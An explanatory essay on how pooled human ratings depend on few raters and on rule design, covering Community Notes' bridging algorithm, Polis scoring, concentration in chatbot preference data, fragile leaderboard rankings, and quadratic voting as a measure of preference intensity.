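estimate = (*n* × group's own rate + *k* × overall rate) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *k* sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the overall rate is 40%, the group's own rate is 70% and *k* is 10. The estimate is then 55% for a group of 10 and 67% for a group of 100. This protects against reading too much into ten people, but it also makes a community that really is different look more ordinary.

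Homan and colleagues applied their models to about 101,000 judgements by 252 raters. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but combinations of them did. East Asian women were much less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to see problems. Despite the number of judgements, only ten raters were Indigenous. One of the clearest differences was for "Other", which combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one who had chosen "Other" and two who had declined to answer. These seven people weren't a community with a shared outlook, even though the model could estimate how they differed from White raters.

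### How bridging rules work

A platform can build consensus into the score instead of publishing separate results for each group. Bridging rules do this, and the best known determines which Community Notes appear on X.

X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. As Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, explain, it infers their viewpoints entirely from how they have rated other notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current form of the main model. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model then assumes that

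predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Raters who find most notes helpful have high leniency. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single scale that runs from one camp to the other. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. X's software finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once, across about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. It repeats the calculation every hour.

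To be displayed, a note needs a quality of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. "Quality" here means the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. It doesn't directly measure accuracy, so a false note that appealed to both camps could score well.

#### A note that one camp loves

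Suppose 90 raters belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 belong to camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall mean be 0.5 and everyone's leniency be 0. If everyone in A finds a note helpful and nobody in B does, the model has to satisfy two equations:

0.5 + quality + viewpoint = 1 (camp A)

0.5 + quality − viewpoint = 0 (camp B)

The solution is a quality of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.5. In general, the note's quality is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5, and its viewpoint is half the difference between the two rates.

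| Note | A approves | B approves | All raters | Quality | Viewpoint | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Lopsided | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| Broad | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |

The partisan note and the broad note have the same overall approval, but only the broad note passes. Camp A's greater size doesn't help the partisan note, because each camp's approval rate counts equally in this example.

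The real calculation also includes penalties that keep every estimate close to zero unless the ratings support a larger value. The penalty on quality is five times as strong as the penalty on viewpoint. The difference matters most when only one camp has rated a note, because that camp's approval could then reflect either quality or shared views. If only the 90 members of camp A had rated the partisan note, penalties of about the strength that Laprevotte describes would give it a quality of 0.08 and a viewpoint of 0.41. The model would attribute most of the support to viewpoint, even without evidence that camp B would object.

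The penalty on quality also favours notes with many ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has about the same effect as adding nine neutral ratings to every note, much like the pull towards the average in a multilevel model. A note that raters consistently score 0.5 above what the rest of the model predicts would need 36 ratings to reach the threshold.

X has added other models to this one. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes versions for newer regions, languages other than English and particular topics. In November 2025, X introduced the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has first scored them.

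#### Multiplying approval across groups

Polis, an online tool for public consultations, uses a different bridging rule. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts people into groups with similar voting records and then scores each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member will agree as

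(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an estimate of one half.

If the two camps from the Community Notes example were Polis groups, the partisan statement would get 91/92 from camp A and 1/12 from camp B, for a score of 0.08. The broad statement would get 82/92 and 10/12, for a score of 0.74. The Computational Democracy Project intends for even one small group, if united in opposition, to be able to stop a statement from scoring highly.

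Multiplying the groups' approval rates can, however, favour a statement that most of the larger group does not support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 60 approvals spread across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. Ignoring the small additions to the vote counts, the product is 0.36 if 60% of each group approves, but 0.43 if everyone in the smaller group and only 30 people in the larger group approve. Remesh, another consultation platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which would favour the even split by 60% to 43%.

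Both scores depend on how the platform draws the groups. Remesh usually specifies them in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, while Polis infers them from the votes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) recalculated the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations and got the same number as Polis in only 70. A different grouping can change a statement's score even if nobody changes their vote.

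Blair and colleagues suggest scoring each statement over many divisions of the participants instead of a single one. For each of the other statements, their method splits participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides. The final score is the average over all these splits. In their experiments, these scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than those from the method Polis uses.

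A bridging rule can only protect the groups that its calculation includes. The broad note in the table has ten objectors, nine in camp A and one in camp B. They might all be deaf users who object that the note misdescribes sign language. The model has only one scale of viewpoint, and deaf people fall on both sides of it, so the note passes even though the people it concerns all oppose it. This is the same problem as in the example of the town with the tenth community, but here it occurs in a system designed to prevent it.

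### Blocking true but divisive notes

The main objection to bridging rules is that one camp can keep an accurate note from appearing by refusing to rate it helpful. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had not gained enough agreement to appear. More generally, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that only 11.5% of about 1.8 million notes gained enough agreement to be published. The rule may therefore fail on the subjects where people most need a correction.

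Defenders reply that majority rule would be worse, because the 90 members of camp A could attach any note they liked, true or not, to the posts of the other ten. Stewart and colleagues say that majority voting would encourage biased notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues review research which found that contributors are more likely to rate a note as unhelpful when a political opponent wrote it. This finding supports both sides of the argument, since it suggests that a camp may well reject accurate notes, but also that approval from a single camp is weak evidence of a note's accuracy.

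The reply is a persuasive defence of requiring support from both camps, but the requirement still has drawbacks. When a note isn't displayed, the misleading post goes uncorrected, and readers can't tell whether the note failed because it was wrong or because it was unwelcome. Agreement doesn't establish what is true, so a platform that wants to correct disputed falsehoods needs another source of evidence, such as professional fact-checkers.

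Some notes, however, go undisplayed because too few people rated them, rather than because a hostile group opposed them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undisplayed notes that had passed every check except the quality threshold. About a third would eventually have passed that too if they had kept receiving similar ratings.

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already displayed. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, and the note must also pass some safeguards. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X displayed. Laprevotte judged their quality using ratings from contributors who were shown notes at random, since people who choose what to rate may have strong views on the subject. These contributors found the added notes helpful 85.8% of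 the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes that X displayed. The rule would display many notes that X leaves out because they lack raters, but it would do little to help an accurate note that one camp firmly rejects.

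## How few raters a pooled result can depend on

A bridging rule can stop one large camp from outvoting another, but a handful of people may still supply most of the ratings within each camp. This matters if those people are influential, meaning that the result would change without their ratings. A rater can be active, giving many ratings, without being influential.

In a vote that ends 51 to 50, everyone on the winning side is influential, because losing any one of them would produce a tie. In the hundred-person example, each of the ten people who strongly prefer A casts 30 votes, but none is influential alone, because A would still win by 270 votes to 90 if one left. B would win only if at least eight of the ten left.

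### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters is how many equally active raters would carry the same statistical weight as the actual, unequal pool. If each rater's weight is the number of ratings they gave,

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 390, and their squares add up to 10 × 30² + 90 × 1², or 9,090. The effective number of raters is 390² ÷ 9,090, or about 17. It would be 100 if everyone had voted once, and close to 1 if one person had cast nearly all the votes.

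The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If raters' opinions are independent and equally variable, the average is as noisy as a poll of 17 people. A's 77% share of the votes therefore has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. An analyst who assumed the 390 votes came from 390 people would report a margin of 4 points.

Only 10 of the hundred people prefer A, so even the wider margin does not include the true level of support. The effective number measures random noise and does not show that the busiest raters hold different views from everyone else.

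The formula also assumes that a person's votes all repeat the same opinion. If people rate different items, each person's later ratings add some information. If the correlation between any two votes by the same person were 0.1, the 390 votes would carry as much information as about 121 independent ones.

### The removal test

The effective number depends only on how many ratings each person gave, so it can't show whether the result would change without some of them. An analyst can find out with a removal test:

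1. Compute the result from all the ratings, and record the part that matters, such as the winner or the list of published notes.
2. Rank the raters by activity.
3. Remove the top 10 with all their ratings, then the top 100, the top 1,000 and so on. Leave everything else unchanged.
4. Recompute the result each time, including any estimates of raters' leniency or viewpoint.
5. Record how much has changed, and the smallest removal that changed it.
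6. Repeat the test, removing the same number of ratings from randomly chosen raters.

The last step is needed because any loss of data can tip a borderline result, whoever supplied the data.

An analyst can look for influence instead of activity by searching for the raters or votes whose removal would change the result most. This finds weak points that the ranking by activity misses. However, the analyst chooses what to remove after seeing the result, so almost any close result will look fragile.

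### Community Notes without its busiest raters

X publishes the ratings and code behind Community Notes, so outsiders can run a removal test on the real system. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues did so in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), using about 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million raters between January 2021 and December 2025. Roughly 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings, and the Gini coefficient was 0.78. Note-writing is somewhat less concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68 and the top 10% of contributors writing 58% of notes, according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues.

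#### Are the busiest raters more partisan?

Nudo and colleagues looked at 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that earlier research had labelled Republican or Democratic. They gave each rater with at least 30 ratings a score from −1 (Democratic-leaning) to 1 (Republican-leaning). If a note says that a Republican's post is misleading, a "helpful" rating moves the rater's score towards −1 and a "not helpful" rating moves it towards 1.

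They then sorted the raters into ten equal groups by activity and fitted two bell curves to the scores in each group. Ashman's *D* measures how far apart the two curves are, compared with their typical width:

*D* = |mean 1 − mean 2| ÷ √((variance 1 + variance 2) ÷ 2)

A *D* above 2 indicates two distinct camps. *D* was between 2.7 and 2.9 in the four least active groups of raters, 3.63 in the ninth group and 4.17 in the most active group, which also leaned Republican. Even light raters fall into two camps, but the split is much clearer among heavy raters.

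Part of this difference may come from the method. A score based on 30 ratings is less precise than one based on thousands, and the extra noise widens the curves for light raters, which lowers *D*. The score also mixes raters' verdicts with their choice of what to rate. Someone who rates only accurate notes on Republicans' posts, and calls them all helpful, gets −1 without judging any note unfairly. Heavy raters tend to return to the same targets. By the study's estimate, the number of different authors whose posts a rater sees notes on and rates levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if raters chose at random.

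#### Rerunning the algorithm

For the removal test, Nudo and colleagues kept the notes and the algorithm the same, but switched off the lock that normally fixes a note's status after two weeks. With all ratings included, 152,565 notes were visible to the public. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of these (3%) were no longer visible. Another 7,768 notes lost the status "not helpful", which makes X hide a note's text from contributors unless they choose to open it.

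Removing the 10,000 most active raters had a larger effect. The old and new lists of "not helpful" notes then had an overlap of only 69%, meaning the number of notes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Those 10,000 people are about 0.8% of all raters. (The preprint prints 0.007%, which is the fraction before its conversion to a percentage.)

Nudo and colleagues call the system structurally unstable. That seems too strong for the smallest removal, since 97% of visible notes stayed visible, but it is still remarkable that ten people out of 1.3 million could affect thousands of notes. The concentration of ratings among raters doesn't explain this, because if 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings, the effective number of raters could still be as high as 400,000. More likely, the ten matter because each note gets few ratings, about 84 on average, and some notes are close to the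 threshold. Because the model estimates all raters and notes together, the ten could even affect notes they never rated.

The study compared each rerun with the full data, not with a rerun that dropped the same number of ratings at random. Its figures therefore don't separate the effect of losing the busiest raters from the effect of having less data. They also don't account for ratings that other people might have added if the busiest raters had been absent.

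### Deliberate suppression and disappearing notes

The busiest raters are not necessarily trying to manipulate anything. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate manipulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Because the data was simulated, they knew which notes were truly helpful. Some of the simulated raters were saboteurs, who judged poor notes honestly but marked good ones down.

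X's algorithm has a filter that excludes raters who often disagree with a note's final status. The filter worked fairly well while saboteurs made up less than about 10% of raters. At about 12%, saboteurs who marked down every good note changed the final statuses themselves, so the filter no longer excluded them. The algorithm then published only unhelpful notes. These saboteurs acted independently. Coordinated groups of 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes they targeted.

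Twelve per cent of X's real raters would be more than 150,000 accounts, so sabotage of the whole system seems unlikely. A more practical concern is that, even when all the simulated raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition Truong and colleagues tried with ratings as sparse as those on X. When every rater rated every note, it failed to publish only 1.3%.

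A few people may be enough to suppress a few notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five X accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect. An unusually high share of the notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts later disappeared. Indicator did not find out who ran the five accounts, and it says some of their arguments were right.

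Some of these notes might have disappeared anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* tracked 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and X later stopped displaying 13,202 of them (30.2%). Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on political posts or on posts by verified or widely followed accounts, and the Conservative posts fit that description well.

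The same study suggests that a small group of opponents causes many of the disappearances. In the four hours before and after a note appeared, raters whose past ratings clashed with those of the note's author gave only 7.9% of all ratings. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings this group submitted after the note appeared, helpfulness scores rose most for notes that had disappeared.

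However, removing a note's likely critics will usually raise its score whether or not the critics were right. The researchers argue that the critics were mostly partisan, partly on the grounds that they became more negative even about notes citing high-quality sources. But chance probably plays a part too, because a run of favourable early ratings can push a weak note over the threshold, and later ratings will tend to bring it back down.

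### Who supplies preference data

Far fewer people supply preference data for training chatbots. About 20 crowdworkers gave roughly 80% of Anthropic's early comparisons at one stage of the project. The effective number of raters would be highest if those 20 each contributed 4% and a huge crowd supplied the rest, but it would still be only 1 ÷ (20 × 0.04²), or about 31.

Anthropic drew on more people when it asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attempts by 324 people. At each turn, the crowdworker picked the more harmful of two responses, and Anthropic used many of these choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, so the effective number of raters was at most about 77.

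Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template asking for insulting terms, changing only the target and the first letter. Ganguli and colleagues repeated their main analysis controlling for the most prolific workers, and their conclusions about which chatbots were hardest to provoke still held. This supports the comparison between chatbots, but it doesn't show how a scoring model would have turned out without those 50 people.

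OpenAI came closer to testing this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked responses to roughly 33,000 prompts. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

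The small drop suggests that no fifth of the team was essential. There was also little room for improvement, because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But OpenAI chose the team with a screening test, so agreement among its members is weak evidence about anyone else. A second set of contractors who had not taken the test also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, although they came from the same suppliers. A small group within the team whose preferences the models predicted badly would not show up in any of these averages.

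Small teams were common at the time. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, relied on 70 full-time crowdworkers.

Some newer datasets draw on many more people. PRISM (2024) has participants from 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 40% of them came from the United States or the United Kingdom. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by about 3,500 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, an average of 67 each. For more than 2,500 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so a researcher can check whether the majority preference would change without one or two of them.

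PLURAL is about twice as large, with roughly 500,000 comparisons, but language models wrote all of them from the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries. Writing more comparisons from the same answers would enlarge the dataset, but the effective number of raters could never exceed 2,000. A community that makes up 2% of a country would typically have two people in the sample.

### Leaderboards that a few votes can change

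A ranking can depend on very few votes even when thousands of people take part. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined several ranking sites and searched for the smallest set of votes on each whose removal would change the leader. For two closely ranked chatbots, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the scores. They then dropped the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the whole ranking. Refitting confirms any change they report, but their method can miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

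| Ranking | Votes or games dropped | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first place. In both votes, one version had lost to a much weaker chatbot, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have a large effect under the Bradley–Terry model, in which each vote pulls on a chatbot's score in proportion to

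actual result − predicted chance of winning

with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95. One such loss cancels out 19 wins.

The two votes could have come from two people or from one. They were influential because of which side they favored and how close the contest was, and whoever cast them need not have been especially active. Dropping two votes at random would almost certainly not have changed the result. The top of the basketball ranking was also fragile, even though professional games have clear winners, which suggests that close contests are a large part of the explanation.

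A tiny lead is very weak evidence that one model is better than another. Publishing a margin of error helps, but Huang and colleagues found that a few votes could also change rankings that allowed for uncertainty. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because experts judged carefully designed questions, though it also ranked only six models.

Small numbers of votes matter more when someone chooses them deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred fake votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's rankings. Hiding the chatbots' names gives limited protection. Other researchers found that an attacker could often tell which chatbot had written an answer. Careless voting can have similar effects. In another study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two chatbots by up to five places.

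### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to limit heavy raters is a cap on how many ratings from each person count. Another is to give each additional rating from the same person less weight, for example by using the square root of the number of ratings. In the example of the hundred people, these rules give very different results:

| Rule | Weight for A | Weight for B | A's share | Effective number of raters |
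|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts | 300 | 90 | 77% | 17 |
| At most 9 votes per person | 90 | 90 | 50% | 36 |
| Square root of each person's votes | 55 | 90 | 38% | 54 |
| At most 3 votes per person | 30 | 90 | 25% | 80 |
| One vote per person | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100 |

The strictest rule loses no information here, because everyone is answering the same question and the extra votes are repeats. If the 390 votes were judgements of 390 different responses, the rule would discard useful information. Reducing the weight of heavy raters would then usually be a better compromise than a low cap, since it keeps some information from every judgement.

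Heavy raters are also often the most experienced. Bai and colleagues kept working with their most prolific crowdworkers after vetting them, and a strict cap would have discarded most of those workers' output. Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the templates in Anthropic's other dataset show. A developer should therefore check the quality of heavy raters' work before deciding how much of it to use.

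The main drawback of limiting the most active raters' influence on Community Notes would be fewer published notes. Nudo and colleagues suggest caps or lower weights for these raters but tested neither. When they removed ten people in a test, thousands of notes lost the support they needed, which suggests how large the loss could be. Many notes already fail for lack of ratings, and X can't count on newcomers to make up for lost ratings. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who did so in late 2024.

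One person can also get around a cap by opening several accounts. X makes this harder by requiring contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. For leaderboards, Huang and colleagues mention proposals for logins, limits on how fast people can vote, and software that detects suspicious votes. Each of these measures makes cheating take more effort, but probably also puts off some honest voters.

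Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing notes that includes a kind of robustness test. The rule limits the weight of any single rating. It then adds an imaginary opposing rating of the maximum weight, first from one camp and then from the other, and publishes the note only if it would still qualify. In a replay of past data, the rule would have published about 75% of the notes that X had displayed, typically 0.9 hours earlier. The test guards against only one additional hostile rating, so five accounts acting together could still defeat it. The margin can be made larger, but fewer notes would then qualify.

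Recruiting more people avoids discarding anyone's work, but it is expensive and reduces the influence of heavy raters slowly. If another 900 people joined the hundred in the example and voted once each, the effective number of raters would rise from 17 to only 167, because the ten heavy raters would still cast 300 of the 1,290 votes. If all 1,000 people voted once each, the effective number would be 1,000.

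New raters also can't express a preference that the available choices leave out. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as developers do when they collect comparisons, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer reflecting traditional values or none that put security first. Such answers became much more common, without recruiting more raters, when the researchers asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values.

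## Strength of preference and whether it should count

Limiting each person to one vote stops people from gaining influence by voting often, but it also gives weak and strong preferences the same weight. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered a majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority that strongly prefers another. He thought someone who accepts majority rule when both sides' preferences are about equally strong might find it intolerable in this case. But according to reading notes on adambrown.info, he also concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem.

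*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) gives a domestic example. Two couples are deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, see a film, listen to chamber music or just talk. Three of them hardly mind, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to sit and chat. Letting him have his way seems fair because the others lose little. It would seem less fair if he got his way for this reason every week.

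### What intensity is

Intensity is how much better or worse an outcome is for a person, as that person sees it. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) represents a person's view of a policy as a number from −1 to 1. The sign shows which side the person is on, and the distance from zero shows the intensity. People closer to either end are assumed to be more likely to make sacrifices for their view, such as giving up time to protest. This link to behaviour makes intensity easier to study, though people who care a lot may still stay at home because they are afraid or busy.

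It is easy to confuse intensity with four other things:

- Frequency of acting. A person with a free evening may cast thirty votes on a question that hardly matters to them.
- Loudness. Some people write angrily about small annoyances, and others describe serious losses politely.
- Certainty. Almost everyone would pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone would pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this contrast to show that near-unanimous choices can conceal a vast difference in importance.
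- Need. People need some things for their health, safety or basic opportunities whether or not they realise it. A student who has never heard of a grant can need it badly without having any preference about it.

### Measuring intensity

The simplest method is to ask people how strongly they favour something, on a scale from "a little" to "a great deal". Such scales are cheap and provide some information, but people use them differently. One person's "extremely important" may be another's "fairly important". The steps also have no fixed size, so a rating of 5 does not indicate a preference five times as strong as a rating of 1. And because respondents give up nothing by answering strongly, they can choose the top of the scale for every question.

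Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing each person's answers only with that person's other answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) does this with response times, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some annotators are quicker than others, so the method ranks each annotator's choices separately from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to match the rankings. In simulations, it matched the performance of standard training while using 61–83% as much data. However, ranking each annotator separately cannot show which of two annotators cares more.

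#### Money and time

A dollar is a fixed unit, but the amount a person would pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. Suppose two people care equally about keeping a feature, and a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer one. If the richer person would pay $100, the poorer one would pay only $10. Measuring how much time people would spend replaces this bias with another, because a retired person can give an afternoon to a campaign more easily than a nurse with two jobs.

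A common correction divides each person's figures by the typical spread of those figures. If one rater offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements and another offers $10, $20 and $30, the corrected figures are identical. That is right if the second rater is simply richer but wrong if they care ten times as much, and we cannot tell which is true from the offers alone.

#### Quadratic voting

The best-known attempt to make people reveal how strongly they feel is quadratic voting, which the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed for politics in *Voting Squared* (2015). People buy votes, and *n* votes on one issue cost *n*². Paying in dollars would give the rich an advantage. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) describes Weyl's preferred version, in which every voter gets the same number of credits to spend, such as 100 a year.

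| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Suppose a voter with 100 credits faces two issues, schools and parks. Winning on schools is worth 4 to her and winning on parks is worth 3, and each vote is equally likely to affect the result on either issue. Her best choice is to maximise

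4 × (votes on schools) + 3 × (votes on parks)

without spending more than 100 credits. Ten votes on schools would score 40, and seven on each issue would score 49. The best she can do is eight votes on schools and six on parks, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits and score 50. Her votes are then in the ratio 4 to 3, the same as the values she places on the issues. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to put all 100 on schools, and her votes would not reveal that she cares about parks almost as much.

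A voter for whom the two issues are worth 40 and 30 would also buy eight votes and six. Credits therefore show how one person's preferences compare with each other, but not with anyone else's. If the choice between A and B were the only question, all hundred people would spend all their credits on it and get ten votes each. B would win by 900 votes to 100, the same proportion as by headcount. Equal credits help a strongly motivated minority only when there are several issues, because its members can then give up influence on the ones they care less about.

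### Does quadratic voting measure intensity better?

Cavaillé and colleagues tested quadratic voting on 3,551 American adults in 2018. They asked everyone about the same ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and equal pay, and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. One group answered on an ordinary scale. Another used the same scale and then rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies.

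The researchers then checked which answers best predicted what people did. Respondents could promise part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won, to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and reward or punish another participant for earlier donations.

All three methods measured some intensity of preference, but quadratic voting did so most consistently. Its answers were more strongly related to donations than answers on the ordinary scale were, and at least twice as strongly in the later tasks, although the smaller sample made those estimates less precise. Adding the importance question strengthened the relationship by at most half, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

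The equal-pay question shows where the improvement comes from. On the ordinary scale, most men and women strongly supported equal pay, so their answers looked much the same. When respondents used credits to vote, women made up a steadily larger share of those casting more votes for equal pay. Many men apparently supported it but preferred to use their credits on other issues.

Quadratic voting had drawbacks too. Respondents had to watch a 90-second explanation, and about 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. A tight budget may also have forced some people to make arbitrary cuts. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each buy three votes may not care equally about the issue.

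In two separate experiments on charities and video-watching, Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) asked participants how they would divide a possible $35 prize between keeping it and donating it to the options in the survey. Quadratic surveys matched these donations better than ordinary scales did, and they worked better with medium or large budgets than with small ones.

### Graded feedback in AI training

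Some researchers now train models on graded preferences instead of reducing each one to a choice of the better response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from ratings, on a scale, of how much better one response is than another. The gap between the scores it gives the two responses therefore reflects the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements by asking raters what they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, though no money changed hands. Raters reported that naming a price took only about 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement scored 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the more formal one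 scored 0.13.

A simple first test of these prices used two models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could judge each model as a whole. Training on prices favoured the model that the rater preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In a more realistic test, both methods produced the preferred response about half the time, but training on prices did better, by 57% to 53%, when each case was weighted by its price. It did worse on style, by 56% to 67%, as one would expect from a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones.

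This is good evidence that graded feedback helps a developer decide which faults to fix first, but much weaker evidence about disagreements between people. Whitfill and Slocum aimed to serve only the developer's preference, and they rescaled each rater's prices to a common spread. This removes the information a developer would need to judge whether one rater has more at stake than another.

### The argument for giving strong preferences more weight

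The usual argument has three premises:

1. What matters in a collective choice is how much people gain or lose.
2. It is possible to compare one person's gains and losses with another's.
3. The available signal, such as a rating or a payment, tracks those gains and losses.

If all three are true, a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small benefit to many, so strong preferences should count for more.

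#### Equal votes and rights

Many people reject the idea that only gains and losses matter. Kendall and Carey quote the political theorist Henry Mayo, who accepted that a lukewarm majority should overrule a passionate minority, even one almost as large. They point out that he offered little defence of this beyond suggesting that such cases would be rare. A better defence is that an equal vote expresses equal standing. Being easily upset doesn't entitle Mr Smith to more say than his wife every evening. Rights are another difficulty for the idea that only gains and losses matter, because an accused person should have a fair trial however badly other people want a conviction.

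Supporters of weighting can reply that strength of preference should count only within limits set by rights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer might do something similar. The method maximises total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than they would with a chatbot that picked between responses at random. The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Ordinary training and maximising total welfare without a floor each left some of these people worse off than random choice would. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose.

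Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) objects that serving people's current preferences efficiently is too narrow an aim for politics, because voting rules can also change what people want. If a platform gives more weight to strong feelings, users have a reason to work themselves up, and organisers have a reason to encourage them.

Kendall and Carey consider intensity for a different reason. People who keep losing on matters they care deeply about may stop cooperating, so a political system should help each side anticipate how the other will react. They deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. Their argument is about stability, and on its own it would favour whichever group could cause the most trouble.

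#### Comparing one person with another

Nobody can directly observe whether Ann's 10 represents the same value as Bob's 10. If all of Ann's values doubled, she would make the same choices, including between gambles, but her influence on a total would double. In the example of the hundred people, A wins on average value only if each of the ten gains more than nine times as much from A as each of the ninety gains from B. The reported ratio is 10 to 1, so A wins. But if the ten overstate their gains by 15%, perhaps because they use the scale more generously, the true ratio is about 8.7 to 1 and B should have won.

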